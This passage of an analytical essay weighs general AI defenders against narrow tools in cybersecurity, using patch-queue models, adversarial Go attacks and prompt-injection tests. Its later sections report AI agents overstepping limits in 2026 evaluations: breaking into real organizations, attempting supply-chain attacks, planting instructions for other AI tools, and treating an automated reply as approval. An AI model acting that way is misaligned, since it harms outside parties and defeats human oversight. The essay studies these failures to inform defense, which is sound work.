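Even this experiment would test only breadth within software if all the attacks exploited software flaws. A test of the breadth argument would need some attacks that cross domains, as in the cloned-voice case.

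### A general model with one defensive job

A company that uses Mythos Preview only to search for flaws has a narrow service built from general AI. A coding agent that can propose repairs but can't install them is another such service.

This arrangement supports Drexler's view more than it supports the breadth argument, because it doesn't need one agent that acts in every domain. The checks around the model can also be narrow, such as a fuzzer that tests its repairs.

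But it also counts against the view that defenders can manage without general AI at all. The fuzzer missed 29 of the 63 flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge, and systems that included general models found 22 of those. A purely specialized model might eventually do as well, but these tests don't show that. So someone who wants to stop people from developing more capable general models has to accept that defenders might lose better tools, and argue that attackers would lose more.

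## Whether finding weaknesses or repairing them is the limit

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how the credit agency Equifax lost records on about 148 million Americans in 2017. On 6 March, the makers of a program that Equifax used announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax's staff repaired their systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in on 13 May, and Equifax didn't notice until 30 July.

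A better tool for finding flaws would have made no difference in this attack, because the flaw was public and a repair existed. If most attacks are like this one, slow repair is a bigger problem for defenders than lack of intelligence, and a more general AI will help them only where it speeds up repair. The fourth premise of the breadth argument, that no fixed set of tools can close gaps as fast as an attacker finds them, would then be mostly about how fast people install updates.

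### A stock of flaws that can run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict. They used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws. In both models, extra investment favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high enough.

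A simplified calculation shows why this happens with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds each flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100 × p × (1 - p) on average.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
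|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

More searching helps the attacker until the defender has found about 50% of the flaws, because up to that point the defender has missed most of what the attacker finds. After that, the defender has already repaired most of it. In Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian, the share found is low, and Buterin expects AI to make it high for software. But if the attacker needs only one flaw, the defender has to find almost all of them, since even at 99% the attacker probably still has one.

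The calculation assumes that the number of flaws is fixed and that finding a flaw is as good as repairing it. Murphy and Stone point out that real systems keep changing. Companies add functions, suppliers change their code, and even repairs can introduce new flaws. If both sides take the same time on average to find a new flaw, the attacker finds it first about half the time, and doubling the speed of both sides doesn't change that. New code therefore removes the defender's long-run advantage unless the defender can search it before release.

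Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a similar result about attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works. If repairs succeed and later updates don't undo them, the defender will have stopped all N attacks with probability 1 - δ after at most

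ln(N/δ) / ε

rounds, rounded up. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 231 rounds are enough for 99% confidence. Doubling the number of attacks adds only 14 rounds. But if new attacks keep becoming possible, the defender may eventually stop every particular attack and still have one open at every moment.

Repairs that stop a whole family of attacks save far more time. In another of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, each round tests one attack chosen at random. With 1,000 attacks, repairing them one at a time would take about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to ten equal families and one repair stops a whole family, it would take about 29 rounds. Memory-safe languages have a similar advantage over fixing buffer overflows one at a time.

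### Repair as a queue

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat a system's open flaws as a queue. If N(t) is the number open at time t, then

N(t+1) = max(N(t) + new flaws - repaired flaws - exploited flaws, 0).

The defender races to repair each flaw before an attacker exploits it, and the model counts only the first successful attack on each flaw. In the example about AI, the defender has a fixed total capacity for repairs, while attacks become more frequent as the queue of unrepaired flaws grows. Yun and colleagues compare a world without AI to one where AI speeds everything up fourfold and one where it speeds up everything except repair.

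| Per unit of time | New flaws | Repair capacity | Exploited flaws, as reported | Exploited flaws, if flows balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | about 2.5 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | about 10 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | about 17.5 |

The reported figures seem too low. A flaw leaves this queue only when someone repairs or exploits it, so if five arrive and defenders can repair at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5 in the long run. The corrected figures in the last column show the same pattern. When AI helps both sides equally, attackers exploit the same share of flaws as before, but four times as many in a given period. When only repair stays slow, attackers exploit most of the flaws.

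The fourfold increase depends on assuming that AI also makes new flaws arrive four times as fast. If flaws kept arriving at 5 per unit of time while attacks and repairs both became four times faster, the repair capacity of 10 would exceed the arrivals. In the same model, attackers would then exploit fewer than 0.1 flaws per unit of time. Faster repair is therefore much more valuable if AI doesn't also greatly increase the amount of new flawed code.

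Yun and colleagues also fitted their model to 4,410 flaws recorded in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Repair times had a heavy tail, meaning very long delays were much more common than they would be if every open flaw had the same chance of repair each day. Some flaws can therefore stay open for a very long time even when the average repair time is short.

In a simulation based on these records, a learning program set the level of repair effort at each moment. Yun and colleagues report that it cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% without a larger overall budget. The program used only the length of the queue, so it was a very narrow tool. But the simulation did not account for how hard each flaw was to fix, so it can't show how many of the real delays came from poor planning rather than difficult repairs.

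### When attackers multiply

An open flaw can do more damage than this model allows, because many attackers may use it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models attackers gathering around each flaw until the defender repairs it. Each active attacker attracts others at rate λ, and exploits the flaw and leaves at rate θ, so the number of attackers tends to grow at rate λ - θ. The defender discovers the flaw at rate δ and must then repair it. New flaws arrive at rate γ and the defender can repair μ of them per unit of time, so the effective repair rate is μ - γ.

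The average number of successful attacks per flaw is finite only if

λ - θ < δ and λ - θ < μ - γ.

If the number of attackers grows faster than either defensive rate, the average is infinite. A few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attackers that they drive the average up without limit, even though not every flaw suffers endless attacks.

In Cosandal and colleagues' example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25, and effective repair is the slower defense at 0.20. Attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. By the paper's formula, doubling only the discovery rate reduces that average to about 16, while doubling only the repair capacity reduces it to about 5.

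Then AI doubles the abilities of both sides. Attackers now grow at 0.55, because they attract others twice as fast but leave at the old rate. Effective repair rises to 1.20, but discovery rises only to 0.50, slower than attackers grow, and the average therefore becomes infinite. Raising discovery to 0.60 would bring the average down to about 13. So repair isn't always the limit in this model. Once a defender speeds up repair enough, discovery becomes the limit, and the defender then needs AI that is better at finding flaws.

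The infinite average depends on attackers attracting others indefinitely. Cosandal and colleagues also model interest in a flaw that fades, and the average then stays finite. The threshold suggests that long delays can become much more dangerous, but it shouldn't be read as a prediction, because real attackers eventually run out of vulnerable computers.

### Organizations that repair late

Evidence from actual attacks points more to repair as the limit. In 2017, WannaCry, a program that spread between computers, locking people's files and demanding money, caused more than $4 billion in losses, even though Microsoft had released a repair about two months earlier. Many companies still rely on old software, have too few security staff and install updates late. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations" and cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy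 of applying security updates within two weeks.

Writing the repairs was seldom the problem. Google's Project Zero, which searches for unknown flaws, found that software makers met its deadline, normally 90 days, for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. But a repair may have to pass through several companies before it reaches the people who need it. In 2014, programmers quickly fixed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. Makers of industrial controllers and firewalls then took weeks to add the fix to their own products, test them and send out updates. Some makers of such products had already gone out of business.

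Publishing a repair also helps attackers by showing them where the flaw is. One of the two authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published descriptions and the programs' records of changes. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into the first installation in under four hours, and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. A company that takes two weeks to install an update would be too late to stop an attack this fast.

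Garfinkel and Dafoe's result doesn't help these organizations, because only the attacker's effort is increasing. In the earlier example with 100 flaws, suppose the defender finds and repairs only 10%. If AI raises the share the attacker finds from 10% to 90%, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 81. The survey and two attacks from 2017 show that well-known companies have left publicly known flaws open for months, but they don't show how quickly the typical company installs repairs today.

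### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The attacks on websites that run on PHP involved several delays. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on reporting by WIRED and others, says that people had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI and their own expertise to build working attacks. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI.

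The repair then took about two and a half months. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, PHP's maintainers led the work, with help from OpenAI and security companies. They meant to finish before the public learned of the flaws, but the details leaked on 20 October. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reports that the maintainers released the repairs on 21 October, a day earlier than planned.

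By then, attacks were starting before disclosure. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. Even a website owner who installed the update immediately could have been too late.

Many owners couldn't easily install the update. A scan found about 884,000 internet-connected machines running PHP 8.1 or older, versions that no longer get ordinary support. The maintainers wrote limited repairs for some of these versions, but none for 7.3 or earlier. TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* explains that these repairs were meant for people who build PHP from source or have no supplier to provide an update.

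It is unclear how much damage the attackers did. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attacks by 24 October, but the security firm Patchstack said it had confirmed several. Attempts are much easier to count than break-ins, and the millions of attempts may have led to far fewer break-ins.

Defenders also had ways to gain time. Cloudflare began blocking known forms of the attack about nine hours before the announcement. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations that couldn't repair their systems at once to consider taking them offline. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution. Taking a website offline doesn't require AI, but an organization can't keep it offline for long if people depend on the service.

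Intelligence was therefore a limit at one stage. If someone had recognized in 2024 that the old problems were exploitable, the maintainers could have repaired them without a leak or a race. Once the repair existed, the limit was how quickly millions of owners could install it.

### Waiting to see what attackers do

Repairing every weakness in advance is not always sensible. In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore model an attacker who repeatedly strikes the weakest point and a defender who isn't sure beforehand which point that is. An attack reveals the point, and the defender can then protect it. If the defender is uncertain enough, waiting can be cheaper than protecting everything.

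Suppose there are 20 weak points, each costing 10 units to repair, and attackers will strike only two of them. Repairing all 20 in advance costs 200. Waiting to repair each one until it is attacked costs 2 × (10 + L), where L is the loss from one attack. That comes to 80 if L is 30, but 2,020 if L is 1,000.

Waiting for an attack and then repairing the weakness it exposed fails if the first attack is the kind of catastrophe Yudkowsky fears, which allows no second try. It also requires time to make the repair before the next attack, and hundreds of AI agents could strike many weak points at once, before the defender could learn from any one strike.

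Majumdar and Chavan's model of a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds, has a similar limit. The defender sets the rate m at which it finds flaws and the rate μ at which it ends a break-in by repairing the flaw. The attacker sees both and decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up entirely if

m × μ ≥ θ,

where θ is higher if successful attacks are more valuable or searching is cheaper. If θ is 16, rates of 4 and 4 are enough, but so are 1 and 16. Fast repair can make up for slow discovery because it leaves the attacker less time to profit.

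Faster repair doesn't always make break-ins rarer. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker succeeds 58% of the time whether the defender relies on discovery alone or also speeds up repair. Faster repair does cut the average time under attacker control from 0.58 to 0.25 units, counting failed attempts as zero. This helps against a spy who gains a little every hour, but not against a saboteur who needs only a few minutes.

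### Which parts of repair AI could speed up

A general model could help decide which flaws are urgent, as the PHP case suggests, and could write repairs sooner. A 90-day deadline is long when attackers need only hours. Equifax, though, lacked an accurate list of the software on its machines and relied on employees to remember what each application used. Murphy and Stone think AI could keep such a list up to date, but note that standard programs for managing groups of machines already do this automatically.

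Installing repairs is harder to automate because every company has its own mix of old and new systems, and an update can break something important. Murphy and Stone expected this to slow the adoption of AI tools in the companies that most need them. Defenses outside software, such as air filters, also take a long time to install.

An AI agent would remove much of the delay if it could work out how an unfamiliar company's systems fit together, test an update and install it overnight. It would need to adapt and to act autonomously, but only within software. It would also need permission to change and restart almost every machine the company owns.

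## Whether the defending system is itself a weak point

An attacker would like to control an AI agent that can restart every machine a company owns. On the hardest of AISI's test networks, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took hours to gain administrative control. A defending agent may have that control from the start, so an attacker who takes over the agent can skip most of that work.

Narrow tools add to the attack surface too, because they must handle dangerous material. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which a model published a malicious software package on the real internet. A security company's automatic scanner opened the package to check it, and the model then got into more of that company's systems. The model had not been targeting the company, and the package would probably never have reached it without the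 scanner.

### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

Narrow AI can also have blind spots in the one job it does well. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their program won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then capturing the ring. One of the researchers learned the tactic and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

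Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. They expected Go to be a favorable case because the programs play far better than people and an opponent has a limited set of legal moves. People can also teach a novice to defend against the ring quite easily.

The first defense came from KataGo's developer, who had already added positions from known attacks to KataGo's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. The last column of the table shows how often a newly trained attacker won when the defending program searched very thoroughly before each move.

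| Defense | Result against known attacks | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | Never lost to the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Lost a few percent of games | 42% |
| A different type of network | Lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, with less search | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People found the variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs' defenses against one did not carry over to the others. In the nine-round defense, training the last attacker took only 26% as much computing power as training the program it attacked.

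Repair took little effort here, unlike in the companies that take weeks to install an update. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. But each repair stopped too few attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find ways to produce them with less computing power. Their results are from 2024, so they don't show how the newest Go programs would do.

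### A detector that attackers can practice on

A malware detector, like KataGo, may do well against known attacks but badly against somebody who studies it. Suppose it catches 99% of new malicious programs. An attacker buys a copy and privately tests 500 versions of one program, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 - 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and the attacker can then use that version against every company that has the detector. If the attacker had to test on the victim's own system, and the victim responded to the first alarm, the chance of success would be only 1%.

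The attackers in Go had this kind of access. They couldn't see KataGo's parameters, but they could play a fixed copy of it as often as they liked. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs could update themselves while an attacker is still learning. Defenders don't need to guard a signature check against this kind of practice, but they can make practicing against the detector harder by keeping it on their own servers, changing it often, and watching for anyone who sends it many similar files.

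Amateurs can see the danger in the ring, but a more general system might not. Tseng and colleagues point out that large language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. The weakness doesn't come only from being narrow, so making the detector general may not remove it.

### Misleading a defender that reads

A general defender has to read emails, websites, code and logs, some of which an attacker wrote. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in such text, hoping the AI will follow them. This attack can't work on the login key that compares two web addresses, because the key doesn't interpret text.

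OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a general agent that could use websites on a person's behalf. A US government team found two flaws in it that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When the team combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The potential damage depended on what the agent could access, so an attack on an agent with access to a whole company's systems could have done much more.

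That test is old by AI standards, and OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra is much more resistant to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers now include AI agents that try to mislead other AI systems without anyone asking them to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an agent planted instructions where it expected other AI tools to find and obey them.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

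An agent can also do harm without an attacker misleading it. OpenAI considers two ways Astra could lead to severe harm: criminals could use it, or it could take unauthorized actions itself.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs. It announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations in six of those runs. The models' instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access, and the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after its reasoning identified the target as real. A newer, unreleased model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic cautions against seeing a trend in three cases. The two organizations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

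AISI's July test involved 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations, including an attempt to use fake accounts to get malicious code into a public project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm.

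The software developer Simon Willison was not at all surprised by this behavior, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. OpenAI says nobody had told the agents what they could use the internet for. AISI admits that some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

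AISI later tested Astra in a simulation, with the same kind of filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks after AISI stated the limits more clearly. AISI warns that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

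The newer model doesn't always do worse. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A company that chose a model based on either test alone could easily choose the wrong one for its work.

More recent cases involve agents that were not doing security work. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says the agent had been doing research. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents being tested by another company probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but got no private data. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*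 reports that the testers had deliberately given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, but had left the model's built-in safeguards on, so switched-off filters can't explain what the agents did.

In the summer, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. There are more cases now, but most come from tests that told agents to attack something or gave them an impossible goal. None of the agents was defending a network. Still, capable agents have sometimes ignored limits when they were stuck, and a defending agent may well get stuck during an attack.

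### The same model everywhere

If a thousand companies rely on one general model, a trick that misleads it could defeat all their defenses at once. Using different models could reduce this risk, but in Go, changing the model helped much less once the attacker had practiced against the new one. The original attacker won 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo but only 2.5% against a program with a different type of neural network. After practicing on the new program, a version of the same attacker won 78%, even though the program was then searching more thoroughly.

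Using different models therefore makes an attacker do more work, but the models may share a weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the Go programs share one because they all learned by playing against themselves. Language models are also trained in similar ways, and in Yang's test two AI checkers missed the same harmful actions far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Changing suppliers may not prevent unauthorized actions either. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had tested for hacking ability sometimes tried actions that were out of scope or explicitly forbidden.

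### Limits that only the defender obeys

A criminal loses nothing if an agent attacks the wrong company in 29% of its runs, but a lawful defender might have to pay for the damage. Evgeny Zaretskov, a security officer quoted by ITPro, says accountability "does not disappear because an organization used an AI agent", since the organization chose the system and decided what it could do.

The law also restricts what a defender may do on purpose. In most countries, a company that traces stolen data to someone else's server can't break in and delete it. It has to ask the server's owner or the police to act, and the attacker can keep moving the data in the meantime. Privacy law may prevent a hospital from sending its records to a model that another company runs, even if the model would recognize an attack in them. AI companies add their own limits, such as the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's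 investigators.

These limits matter less for defense inside a company's own network. A company doesn't need a court's permission to fix its own software, replace its passwords or disconnect its servers, and those steps ended the attack on Hugging Face. The legal disadvantage is much larger for the kind of defender otto.barten and Martin have in mind, which would have to find and stop a hostile AI anywhere in the world. Removing the limits would be a poor answer, given how the agents in the 2026 tests behaved without them.

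### How much generality the safeguards remove

Limiting a defending agent's access mainly reduces what it can do on its own. An agent that is allowed to read every log but change only a few settings keeps its broad knowledge and can still work out what a new attack is doing, though it may have to ask someone else to stop the attack.

Reading is still risky, because an attacker can mislead the agent through what it reads. A company can have one model read suspicious messages and pass only facts, such as a date or an account number, to a second system that has permission to act. A field that accepts only a date can't carry hidden instructions, but it also can't carry a warning about something nobody foresaw, so this arrangement gives up some ability to adapt. A guard with no goals of its own, like the one Bengio and his colleagues propose, could instead check each action and leave the messages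 whole, but the guard might also be misled.

In principle, a defense can use separate models without losing any kind of generality. But using them costs money, and evidence can get lost between them, just as it does between narrow tools.

Human approval takes time. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, that is about 33 hours of checking a day. If only 50 actions need approval, it is less than two hours, but somebody has to decide which 50. A fixed list that includes deleting data and contacting outsiders is safer than the agent's own judgment, because someone could persuade the agent to make an exception.

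The approval also has to come from a person. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as a yes, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An agent doesn't have to interpret the reply correctly if it can't carry out a risky action until a person unlocks it. AISI makes a related point about the human reviewer who refused the malicious code in July, noting that in several cases only human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, kept the attack from succeeding.

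With all these safeguards, a defender could keep most of its breadth and much of its ability to adapt. It would do worst against an attack that is both new and fast. A program with fixed permissions can respond instantly to attacks that people have planned for, and people can deal with new ones if they have a day. If they have only minutes, the company has to choose between letting the agent act alone and accepting some damage.

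### Gaps covered against risk added

A general defender is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it adds. Let a be the yearly chance of a serious breach with narrow tools alone, g the share of those breaches the general defender would prevent, and B the cost of a breach. Let r be the yearly chance that the defender itself causes serious harm, either by mistake or because someone has misled it, and D the cost of that harm. The defender is worth adding if

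a × g × B > r × D.

The table compares an agent that can change anything in a company with one that has limited permissions. The figures are invented.

| | Full access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a breach with narrow tools (a) | 20% | 20% |
| Share of breaches prevented (g) | 50% | 30% |
| Cost of a failure by the agent, compared with a breach (D/B) | 10 | 1 |
| Highest yearly failure rate worth accepting | 1% | 6% |

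An agent with full access prevents more breaches, but it has to be six times as reliable as one with limited access to be worth using. If an agent handled 1,000 tasks in a year and failed as often as Anthropic's models did in the runs the company reviewed, it would have about a 4% chance of failing at least once that year. That risk would be acceptable with limited access but not with full access. The real failure rate could be much lower, because those models were told to attack and lacked their usual safeguards. It could be higher if attackers were trying to mislead the agent every day.

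A company can measure r over thousands of ordinary tasks and give the agent more access if it does well. This is harder to do with a defender meant to stop a takeover of the world. Its failure could do as much damage as the attack, so D would be about equal to B, and r would have to be smaller than the reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The defender's performance on ordinary tasks might be weak evidence of what it would do with far more power. If Yudkowsky is right, people would also get no second try after a failure.
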